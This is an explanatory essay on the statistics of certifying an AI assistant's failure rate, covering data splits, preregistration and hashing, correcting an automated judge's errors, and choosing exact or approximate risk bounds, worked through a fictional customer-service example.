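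Keeping one decision per patient works well when it removes four records out of 1,000. Keeping one question per customer would be riskier for the electricity supplier if a few customers ask dozens of questions each, because it measures the failure rate for an average customer, while the claim covers the average response. The developer would have to change the claim or use a method for clustered data. Either way, the developer should document in the release how it chose which record to keep.

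Wang and colleagues use four sets instead. In their experiments, they use 10% of the data to propose candidate cut-offs and 35% to find one that meets the target with a margin. They then use another 25% to loosen that cut-off by a limited number of steps, and they set the maximum before looking at those data. They measure the result on the remaining 30%. The 95% confidence covers the choice of the safe starting point, but the guarantee on the final error rate is only marginal. *Learn then Test* gives a high-confidence guarantee and also let the models answer more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons, so it looks like the better choice for certifying a single named system.

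The names of the sets can be misleading. Wang and colleagues use their certification set to find a starting point, while CERTA uses its certification set for the final bound. An auditor should go by how the developer used each set, not by its name.

### Ten tests and one certificate

Clean splits don't help if the developer runs the whole procedure several times and publishes the best result, which has the same effect as trying several random seeds. A model exactly at the 5% limit passes one test at most 5% of the time, but its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests can be as high as

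1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The assistant's own test is slightly stricter. With its limit of 38 failures, such a model passes 4.3% of the time, so the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is about 36%. The published release would look perfect, and an auditor could recompute every number in it.

Repeating the same test mostly helps models that are close to the limit. A model that fails 6% of the time would pass at least one of ten tests only about 1% of the time. Developers have more chances to pass if they can also change what they measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that runs three studies and publishes the one with positive results, and a study that collects eight outcomes and reports two. The assistant's developer could similarly test several failure criteria and certify whichever one passed.

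An auditor who obtains the results of the other nine tests can pool all ten if they covered the same system. Suppose the nine unpublished samples averaged 50 failures each. Together with the published 36, that makes 486 failures in 10,000 responses. The exact test would allow only about 463, so the claim fails even though the published test was correct.

There is good evidence that selective disclosure happens in AI evaluation, although the clearest case concerns rankings rather than safety certificates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous responses. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and found that the leaderboard didn't require developers to publish every score. To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies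 of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so a gap of that size is unsurprising, and a developer could simply have kept the higher one. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

Safety reports can also be selective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers may emphasise the defences they evaluated and omit attacks they never ran or results that are difficult to disclose. An auditor can't tell from a single certificate whether this happened, so the evidence has to come from commitments made before the test.

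### Committing to the test in advance

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that researchers file before they collect or analyse their data. For the assistant, the plan would specify the model version and cut-off, the sampling procedure, the labelling guidelines, the rule for disagreements, the permitted exclusions and the limit of 38 failures. In it, the developer would also state how many tests it intends to run and promise to report all of them. If a public registry then lists ten registrations and the developer has published one result, the auditor knows to ask about the other nine.

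Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". His own study shows that a preregistered plan can be revised. He registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but later realised that they didn't measure it. He added a different benchmark in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control, so readers can see what changed.

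Hashes let an auditor detect changes to the data, which a plan alone can't do. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. Before the run, the developer hashes the files containing the prompts, the split assignments, the guidelines and the code, and publishes the hashes. The auditor later hashes the released files, and a mismatch means that something changed. The developer should also hash the individual labels after labelling, before anyone counts the failures, so that later edits to borderline cases can be detected. A developer can also use hashes to commit to files that it can't publish for privacy reasons.

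*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting information, follows this practice closely. Before producing any model output on a test, the researchers list the system, data files, scoring code and hypotheses in a file with their hashes, and then run the test once. An amendment to one plan has its own hash and time. They also mark data they had already explored as used. However, the paper prints only the first 16 digits of each hash. A dishonest developer who controls both versions of a file could find a pair that match in those digits after roughly four billion attempts, which is within reach of an ordinary computer, so a release should print all 64 digits.

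Someone other than the developer has to timestamp the commitment. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, notes that anyone can forge a file's date by changing the computer's clock. Gracia recorded hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that a file existed by the time of a given block. For three steps of the study, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The plans may well have been written before the results, but the only evidence is the study's own log.

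Even a perfectly timed hash can't show that the labels are correct, that the sample is representative, or that the developer hadn't already run the test privately. Yamada describes researchers who register an experiment only after finishing it, and others who register many nearly identical studies and report the successes. In the same way, a developer could hash ten certification sets, test on all of them and reveal the hash of the one that passed. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to obtain spuriously significant results, adds that plans are often vague and that researchers sometimes quietly change their analyses afterwards.

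The remedy for this is a complete list of tests, kept outside the developer's control. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose such a system for auditing discoveries by AI research agents. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it, and independent ledgers would reveal whether a started audit was left out or private scores were accessed early. So far the researchers have run their audits locally, without the independent authority that the protocol requires, so it is unclear how well the ledgers would work against a developer who tried to evade them.

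A simpler safeguard would remove much of the temptation in the assistant's case. The developer could publish the hash of the full question log and promise to draw its sample with a seed taken from a public lottery result the following week. The developer couldn't choose a favourable sample, or tune the assistant to the 1,000 prompts before the draw, because nobody would yet know which prompts they were.

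## Publishing the automated judge and its error rates

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a judge, a model or classifier that labels responses in place of a human, to evaluate a much larger sample. Suppose the fictional assistant's developer samples another 10,000 customer questions in the same way as the first 1,000, and a judge flags 500 of the responses as failures. Whether the assistant passes depends on how often the judge is wrong. The developer can estimate this by running the judge on the 1,000 responses that people have already labelled, which gives an error table:

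| | People found a failure | People found no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the response | 31 | 19 |
| Judge passes the response | 5 | 945 |

### The flag rate and the failure rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 31 of 36, or 86.1%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, here 19 of 964, or 2.0%. If a model's failure rate is R, the judge flags a fraction TPR of the failures and a fraction FPR of everything else:

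flag rate = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

The flag rate equals the failure rate only if the judge is perfect or its false alarms happen to equal its misses in number. For this judge, that happens at a failure rate of about 12%. Below that, the flag rate is higher than the failure rate because good responses far outnumber failures. Here, a 2% false alarm rate produces 19 of the 50 flags.

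A lenient judge can understate a model's failure rate. Suppose a judge catches only half of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses. If a model fails 8% of the time, the judge would flag about 4.5% of its responses, and a developer who took the flag rate for the failure rate might certify that model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Confidence intervals built on its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracy values where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

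### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues correct for the judge's errors by converting the limit on failures into a limit on flags. Their test has five steps:

1. People and the judge both label a calibration sample, which gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
2. The tester puts the target risk α into the relation above. The result, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, is the flag rate to expect from a model exactly at the limit.
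3. The judge alone labels a large, separate sample, and the tester computes its flag rate.
4. The tester subtracts a margin for sampling error from α′ to get the critical value, c.
5. The model passes if the flag rate is below c.

At 95% confidence, the critical value is

c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

Here n_J is the number of responses in the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good responses in the calibration sample. The first term under the root covers chance variation in the large sample. The other two cover the uncertainty in the TPR and the FPR. Without them, the test would treat both rates as exact.

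For the assistant, α′ is about 6.2% and c is about 5.2%, so the test allows up to 524 flags. The judge raised 500, so the claim passes.

Suppose the judge had wrongly flagged 10 good responses in the calibration sample instead of 19. Its FPR would be about 1.0%, and c would fall to about 4.5%. The same 500 flags would then be too many, and the claim would fail. A more accurate judge leads to this result because fewer of the 500 flags would be false alarms, so more of them would be real failures.

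An auditor therefore can't check the verdict without the error table. A summary such as "the judge agrees with people on more than 97% of responses" would not help, because it is true in both cases (97.6% agreement with 19 false flags and 98.5% with 10).

The developer also has to choose the judge and its prompt using data outside the calibration sample. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing a judge on that sample raises the chance of a false certificate unless the tester corrects for the number of judges tried.

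### What the theorem proves

The abstract of the paper promises "finite-sample" control of false certification, which sounds like the guarantee of an exact binomial test. The theorem is weaker. It bounds the probability of certifying a model over the limit by the permitted error plus a remainder, which shrinks in proportion to

1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀

The theorem gives no value for the leading constant. For the assistant, n₁ is 36, so 1/√n₁ is about 0.17, more than three times the permitted error of 5%. The true excess could well be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large one. It proves only approximate error control, which becomes exact as all three counts grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety certification.

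The theorem also describes the error control as conditional on the calibration data, while the proof averages over the random errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. No conditional guarantee could hold for every calibration sample. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues show four samples of 25 tweets each, which gave estimated FPRs of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53% for the same classifier and judge. With the 53% estimate, the test certified the classifier at a 30% limit, although the classifier was wrong 41% of the time. They picked these samples to show cases where two tests disagree, so the spread is probably wider than usual.

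A developer who needs a strict guarantee could put an exact binomial bound on each of the three rates (flag rate, TPR and FPR), give each bound a third of the permitted 5% error, and take the worst combination. For the assistant, this gives an upper bound of about 6.4% on the failure rate, so the claim would not pass. This method is conservative, and another exact method might give a tighter bound. A developer who uses the normal approximation should describe the 95% confidence as approximate.

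*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives exact bounds on a judge's errors, though for a different purpose. It lets the judge abstain when uncertain and bounds the share of wrong verdicts among the verdicts it does give. The guarantee covers cut-offs fixed in advance, so the paper also reports a version that corrects for searching over many cut-offs. One of its target error rates was 20%, which is too loose to support a 5% limit on failures, because every wrong verdict could be a missed failure.

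### When a judge beats human labels alone

Feng and colleagues compared their test with one that uses only the human labels. Their simulations used a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also ran the comparison on three public datasets. For Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech (tweets), small language models classified the texts, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe response from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model.

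False certifications reportedly stayed within the permitted 5% throughout. With good judges, the test certified acceptable models more often than a test using human labels alone, but with poor judges it could do worse. In simulations with a TPR of 95%, the advantage had disappeared by an FPR of 50%. These results are encouraging, but they give limited evidence about a model that fails 3.6% of the time against a limit of 5%.

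The paper also derives a condition for the judge to be worth using. With very large samples, the judge-based test is more likely to certify an acceptable model than the human-only test if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

For the assistant, taking R as 3.6%, the left side is 0.708 and the right side is 0.761, so the condition fails. Using the judge therefore makes the test weaker than one based on the 1,000 human labels alone, however many responses the judge labels. The condition would hold with 17 or fewer false flags. The test uses the human labels only to measure the judge, not as direct evidence of the failure rate.

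A judge has to be more accurate to be useful when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 3.6%, even a judge that caught every failure would need an FPR below about 3.6% to be worth using. Lee and colleagues derive a similar condition for estimating a rate. Under it, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses needs an accuracy of about 85% to beat human labels alone when half of the responses fail, and about 97% when 3.6% fail. They tested seven recent judges on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so a developer can't assume that a judge that helps on one task will help on another.

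Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for the power that the test loses by estimating the TPR and FPR. They prove that, for a large enough judge-labelled sample, a test with the exact rates would always be better at certifying acceptable models. If the assistant's developer knew that the TPR was exactly 86.1% and the FPR exactly 2.0%, the test would allow 578 flags instead of 524. The developer would need more human labels to close the gap, because about four fifths of the variance comes from the calibration sample. Even an unlimited number of judge labels would raise the critical value only from 5.2% to 5.3%.

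A developer can do less work by assuming that the TPR and FPR lie within a certain range. Feng and colleagues found that this makes the test more powerful, but their tightest ranges were centred on the true rates, which a real developer wouldn't know. If the assumed range is wrong, the test may certify too many bad models, so an auditor should ask where the range came from.

### Two other corrections

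Lee and colleagues solve the relation between flags and failures for the failure rate:

R = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in all three rates. In simulations with 200 calibration examples, it contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution assuming the two samples are independent, which is one reason to keep the 1,000 labelled responses out of the 10,000.

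Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. It takes the failure rate that people found and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the two samples:

R = human failure rate + w × (flag rate on the large sample − flag rate on the labelled sample)

The original method sets the weight w to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses w from the data to reduce the variance. Applied to the assistant, the methods give these estimates and one-sided 95% upper bounds:

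| Method | 19 false flags | 10 false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, exact test | 3.6%, bound 4.7%: passes | 3.6%, bound 4.7%: passes |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6%, bound 4.7%: passes | 4.7%, bound 5.7%: fails |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.6%, bound 4.5%: passes | 4.5%, bound 5.2%: fails |
| PPI++ | 3.6%, bound 4.3%: passes | 4.2%, bound 4.8%: passes |

With 10 false flags, the judge flags 4.1% of the labelled sample but 5.0% of the large one, which suggests the labelled sample happened to contain fewer failures than usual. The original method adds the full 0.9-point difference to the human estimate, and PPI++ adds about two thirds of it. All the judge-based bounds in the table use normal approximations, so they share the weakness of Feng and colleagues' test. Because defensible methods can give different results on the same data, the developer should commit to one before running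 the judge.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered methods typically beat the "Noisy but Valid" test, though not the version with exact error rates. The weight matters when the judge is poor. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of how well judges measure AI's use in occupations, found that a weight of 1 could make estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as those from human labels alone. With a tuned weight, the ratio stayed between 0.96 and 1.02, so using the judge made little difference either way.

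The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen method is that the calibration sample can have a different failure rate from the large sample, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both. The assistant's developer can therefore include more failures in the calibration sample, which is useful because 36 failures give only a rough estimate of the TPR. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a target of about one failure per seven good responses, instead of the one per 27 that random sampling produced. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 does not work with such a sample, because it would estimate the assistant's failure rate at about 11% if half of the calibration responses were failures.

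*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage on real data. When the share of positive labels in the calibration set changed, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by 14 points at the extremes. But the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR), so the estimate is imprecise when the judge is weak.

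For the assistant, PPI++ looks like the best choice because the developer drew both samples from the same population. If the developer had deliberately added failures to the calibration set, Rogan–Gladen would be safer. Those extra failures should not come from responses the judge had flagged, since that would inflate its estimated TPR.

### Moving a judge to a new domain

Developers may want to reuse one error table for several products. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a Rogan–Gladen calibration can work for several tested models if the judge behaves the same way on each, while PPI++ needs human labels on responses from the model under test. The judge may not behave the same way if, for example, a new version of the assistant makes subtler billing errors that the judge misses more often.

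Using error rates measured on another product can make a test too easy to pass. Suppose the developer used an FPR of 3% from another product, but the judge's real FPR on the assistant's responses was 1%. The critical value would rise to about 6.1%, and at that flag rate the true failure rate would be about 5.9%.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had judges state the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a formula to correct these probabilities in one domain, such as mathematics, and applied it in another, such as summarization. They made 1,176 such transfers with 13 judges, eight domains and answers from two models.

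In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling, a correction with two fitted parameters, made the probabilities less accurate than the raw ones 34% of the time when fitted without labels from the new domain. Using labels from the new domain reduced this rate to 12%. For temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, the rate fell from 13% to 9% when the researchers used 16 labelled examples from the new domain. The abstract compares the 34% for Platt scaling with the 9% for temperature scaling, but these figures differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Labels from the new domain clearly help Platt scaling, but their benefit for temperature scaling is uncertain.

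Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a simple warning sign, the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers, could replace new labels. Its correlation with the change in error after Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 on answers from the second model. A formal test based on this difference detected only 13% of the harmful transfers, even with 1,024 labels.

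The study measured probabilities rather than TPR and FPR, so its numbers don't apply directly to an error table. They still suggest that a developer should label responses from the product it wants to certify. Sixteen labels would be far too few for the assistant, because a random sample of that size would usually contain no failures.

### What to release

| Release | What an auditor can do with it |
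|---|---|
| Judge version, settings and dates of each run | Check that the same judge labelled both samples |
| Full prompt, including any worked examples | See what information the judge had |
| Rubric, meaning the criterion as the judge received it | Compare it with the human labellers' guidelines |
| Parsing code, and the rule for combining several verdicts | Turn the judge's text into the same flags |
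| Raw verdicts on all 11,000 responses | Recount the flags and find missing or malformed verdicts |
| Error table, with the human and judge labels for each record | Recompute the TPR, FPR and critical value, overall and by type of question |

The prompt can affect the judge's verdict. In Feng and colleagues' classification experiments, the prompt gave the judge the classifier's own answer and warned that it might be wrong. Even with the warning, seeing the answer could bias the judge towards agreeing with the classifier. An auditor would want to know that the prompt included the answer before accepting a low flag rate.

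The way the code handles unreadable judge outputs can decide whether the assistant passes. Afrin and Shihab found that up to 21% of one judge's outputs didn't follow the required format, and that the rate varied between 2% and 11% when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. They gave malformed outputs a neutral score and checked that excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Suppose the code counted 100 unreadable verdicts, out of the judge's 10,000 on the assistant, as passes. Counting them as failures instead would raise the total to 600 flags, above the 524 allowed. The developer can use either rule, but it has to apply the same one to the labelled sample so that the error table includes the rule's effect.

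The released code also needs to include the rule for combining verdicts. On Jigsaw, Feng and colleagues ran two judge prompts and recorded a failure only when both returned a verdict that the classifier was wrong. They report that this raised the TPR and lowered the FPR compared with either prompt alone. But requiring both verdicts to agree can't raise the TPR if the individual verdicts stay the same, so something else must have differed. Releasing the raw verdicts from each prompt would let a reader find out what.

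### When a proprietary judge is retired

If the provider withdraws a judge, an auditor can still recompute the claim from the raw verdicts and the error table, but nobody can use the judge to relabel the responses or label a new sample. The provider might also update the judge without notice. If this happens after the developer builds the error table in March but before the judge labels the large sample in April, the table describes a different version of the judge from the one that labelled the large sample. Running the judge on the large sample and the sample used for the error table together, in random order, avoids this.

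Afrin and Shihab used one proprietary judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could identify it only by a dated name, so they released its raw responses to all 320 items. Their main judges were open models. They did not record the exact revisions of these models during the first run, but a later run reproduced the scores exactly. An auditor could not repeat a run this way with a proprietary judge that had been retired. An open-weight judge is therefore the better choice for a certificate if its error rates are acceptable.

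An auditor can also use a different judge if the developer kept the text of the responses. The new judge has to label both the 1,000 human-labelled responses and the other 10,000, because the original judge's error table doesn't apply to it. This requires no new human labels. The new judge may flag responses at quite a different rate, but the corrected failure rates should agree within their margins of error.

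Even without a replacement, the auditor can test the old error table by having people label a random 100 of the 500 flagged responses. If that table, with its 19 false flags, is right, about 62 of the 100 should be real failures. If the judge's true false positive rate is closer to the 1% in the other version of the example, about 80 should be.

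## Releasing the code that turns labels into a risk bound

The fictional assistant's developer now has 1,000 human labels, 36 of them failures. A few lines of code can turn these into an upper bound on the failure rate, but the verdict depends on which formula the code uses. At 95% confidence, three standard and valid formulas give bounds of 4.7%, 6.1% and 7.5%. Only the first is within the 5% limit.

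### Three valid bounds on the same labels

All three formulas assume that the responses are independent and that the developer fixed the system and the sample size in advance. (Labels from a judge would first need a correction for the judge's errors.)

The exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate U at which 36 or fewer failures in 1,000 would occur exactly 5% of the time:

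Σ C(1000, k) × Uᵏ × (1 − U)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 36

The solution is about 4.7%. To use the same calculation as a test, Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, replace U with the target risk α and certify if the sum is no larger than the permitted error. With α at 5%, the sum is about 2.1%, so the assistant passes.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the sample size n and the permitted error δ. With R̂ as the average observed loss:

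R̂ + √[ ln(1/δ) / (2n) ] = 0.036 + 0.039 ≈ 7.5%

This bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, including partial scores. Its margin has to be wide enough for the worst case, a variance of 0.25. The assistant's losses have a variance of only about 0.035, so most of the margin is unnecessary.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance V instead of the worst case, and adds a further term because V is itself an estimate:

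R̂ + √[ 2V ln(2/δ) / n ] + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)] = 0.036 + 0.016 + 0.009 ≈ 6.1%

The table compares these bounds with the conformal risk control rule, which offers a weaker, marginal guarantee.

| Method | Result for 36 failures in 1,000 | Most failures allowed in 1,000 | Smallest failure-free sample that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 4.7%, passes | 38 | 59 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6.1%, fails | 27 | 174 |
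| Hoeffding | 7.5%, fails | 11 | 600 |
| Conformal risk control rule | 3.7%, passes | 49 | 19 |

A bound over 5% means that this method can't rule out a failure rate above 5% with 1,000 labels, though the assistant's actual rate may be lower.

For independent pass/fail labels, the exact binomial bound is the best of the three. It doesn't work for graded losses, such as 0.1 for a small billing slip and 1 for dangerous advice, because their total isn't a count of failures. Empirical Bernstein is usually better for graded losses that are mostly close to zero. Hoeffding is better when the losses vary a lot or the sample is small, and the developer knows its margin before collecting any data, which makes planning easier. On 1,000 pass/fail labels, empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding only if the failure rate is below about 14% or above about 86%.

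*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares such bounds on models that extract information, answer questions and classify text, and that may abstain when a confidence score is low. Across 716 configurations at 90% confidence, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 at strict risk targets, empirical Bernstein certified 72, and a betting-based method certified 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding certified more configurations than empirical Bernstein. The comparison omits the exact binomial bound, which applies to pass/fail scores like those used for question answering and classification, so the best available method for those tasks may certify more configurations than these figures suggest.

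The betting method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each response that the risk is below α. With a constant bet of 0.3, each pass multiplies the stake by 1.015 and each failure multiplies it by 0.715. If the true risk is 5% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is enough for a certificate. The assistant's 964 passes and 36 failures would raise the stake to only about 9.7, and no other constant bet does noticeably better.

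Betting lets the developer check the stake after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Doing this with the exact binomial test would create many chances to pass and push the rate of false certificates above 5%. But with betting, the release has to include the betting rule and the order of the records. Kotte's method varies the size of its bets and takes the lowest final stake over 22 orderings, 20 of them random, so an auditor also needs the random seeds.

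The developer should choose the bound before seeing the labels. On pass/fail data, reporting the lower of the Hoeffding and exact binomial bounds does no harm, because the exact bound is never higher. With graded losses, either the Hoeffding or the empirical Bernstein bound could be lower, so a developer who wants to choose after seeing the labels should compute each bound with half the permitted error probability.

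### One name, several numbers

The same named bound can give different results depending on which form is used. Kotte writes Hoeffding's bound with ln(2/δ), the usual form for an interval with both a lower and an upper limit. Using that form raises the assistant's bound from 7.5% to 7.9% and lowers the number of failures allowed in 1,000 from 11 to 7.

The exact binomial bound has the same ambiguity. Many statistics packages return a two-sided interval by default, with 2.5% of the error on each side. For the assistant, the upper end of that interval is about 4.9%, so it still passes with 36 failures. With 37 or 38, it would pass the one-sided test but fail the two-sided one, and a developer could accurately describe either test as "Clopper–Pearson at 95%".

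Some differences are harmless. The original empirical Bernstein bound divides by n − 1 to compute the variance, while Kotte's code divides by n. For the assistant, this changes the bound by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An auditor with the code can confirm this in a minute, but one without it may not know why the last digit is different.

### Why the conformal rule allows 49 failures

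Conformal risk control accepts a set of labels if

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen response as a failure. With 49 failures in 1,000, the left side is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. With 50 failures, it is about 5.1%.

The rule therefore allows 11 more failures than the exact binomial test, and only one fewer than comparing the observed rate with 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass it about 48% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the exact test. A model that fails 6% of the time would pass about 8% of the time.

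A marginal guarantee limits only the average risk over many calibrations, so this isn't a flaw in the method. But if the assistant had 45 failures, a developer using the conformal rule could report that the data "satisfy 5% risk control", and a reader could easily mistake this for the high-confidence claim.

Skipping the statistical margin can make a filter exceed its target error rate much more often. Messoudi and Mansar studied filters that decide which inputs to let through, using six datasets. They compared a method based on the exact binomial test with simpler methods, which either took the model's scores at face value or required only that the observed error rate be within the target. The simpler methods exceeded the target on test data in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for the binomial method. Some of these excesses probably reflect chance in the test data, but that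 would affect both groups.

### The smallest sample that can pass

If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is 0.95ⁿ. The exact test passes a failure-free sample when this chance is at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 responses. At 58, the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high. One failure raises the minimum to 93, and two failures raise it to 124. Stricter limits require many more responses. A limit of 1% requires 299 failure-free responses, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. These counts assume independent responses, so repeated answers to the same prompt don't count in full.

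A developer who labels exactly 59 responses runs a high risk of failing the test with a model that meets the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 3.6% is well within the limit, but it would get through 59 responses without a failure only about one time in nine. Even a model that fails 1% of the time would pass only 55% of the time. With 1,000 responses, the 3.6% model would pass about two times in three, and raising that to nine in ten would take around 1,900. The developer should do this calculation before labelling and publish it, because a sample that is too small gives the developer a reason to run a second test after the first one fails.

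### Tail risk

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose labellers rated the severity of the assistant's 36 failures from 0 to 1, scoring 30 small billing slips at 0.1 each and six pieces of dangerous advice at 1 each. If all 36 had been small billing slips, the failure rate would be the same, but most people would consider the assistant much safer.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the average loss among the worst outcomes. At the 95% level, it averages the worst 5% of responses, which here means the worst 50. For the assistant, this gives

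(6 × 1 + 30 × 0.1 + 14 × 0) / 50 = 0.18

CVaR is only useful with graded losses. With 36 billing slips and no dangerous advice, the assistant's CVaR would be 0.072. On pass/fail labels, it would be 36/50, or 0.72, which is just the failure rate multiplied by 20.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping CVaR and similar risk measures below a limit by filtering responses with an automated score. They tested this with 10,000 prompts and responses from a Llama 2 model. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it provided the automated score. Their preferred method kept the risk within the target on held-out prompts and needed fewer attempts to find an acceptable response than two more cautious methods.

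For the preferred method, the "provable guarantees" in the abstract are only the large-sample kind described earlier. The two conservative methods have finite-sample guarantees, but their bounds can be very loose in the tail. For the assistant, the large-sample formula gives a 95% upper bound on CVaR of about 0.26, while the conservative method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Six responses account for two thirds of the estimate, so the true value is hard to determine and the 0.26 figure is somewhat suspect.

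The paper also shows why an auditor needs the code. To compute the standard error, the method replaces every score below a certain value with that value and takes the variance of the result. The replacement value should be the 95th percentile of the scores, which is 0 for the assistant. But the proof in the preprint's appendix prints it as β, the level itself, which would be 0.95. The next line of the proof is correct only for the percentile, so this looks like a misprint. Someone who implemented the printed definition would get:

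| Replacement value | Standard error | 95% upper bound on CVaR | Verdict for a limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the scores (0) | 0.050 | 0.26 | Fails |
| β, as printed (0.95) | 0.002 | 0.18 | Passes |

The proof of the main theorem also has a reversed inequality, which as written puts a minimum on the chance of exceeding the risk limit instead of a maximum. Neither slip means that the results are wrong, and the risk control in the experiments suggests that the researchers' code used the right definition. An auditor would need the code to confirm this, but the preprint links to an anonymised repository without specifying a version.

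*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports finite-sample guarantees for tail risk with a method that uses binomial tests. The paper evaluates the method on vision tasks, so its value for language models is still uncertain.

If there are only two or three grades of severity, a developer can avoid most of these difficulties by making a separate claim about severe failures. Six severe failures in 1,000 give an exact upper bound of about 1.2%. If the developer wants 95% confidence in both claims together, each gets half of the permitted error. The bound on severe failures then rises to about 1.3%, and the original 5% claim still passes, though it now allows at most 36 failures. This seems a better choice for the assistant than CVaR because it is easier to understand and doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

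### Two published figures that moved

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% time horizons of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines this horizon as the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which a model would succeed half the time. Like safety certificates, these capability estimates depend on analysis code.

METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

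chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp[ −β (log h − log t) ])

Here t is the task length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, 2026, the code also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. For strong models, this pushed the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. METR (2026) describes this as a mistake and reports that fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The fix changed one constant from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible, and left the raw results of the models' attempts unchanged.

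METR then tried other defensible choices, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because its horizon of about 12 hours was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon to 9 hours, even though the performance was strictly better, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve.

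METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and most of the reasonable alternatives fall within them, so a 20% correction is small for this measurement. But a certificate with a pass mark has less room for error. A 20% increase would raise the assistant's bound from 4.7% to about 5.7%, and the claim would fail.

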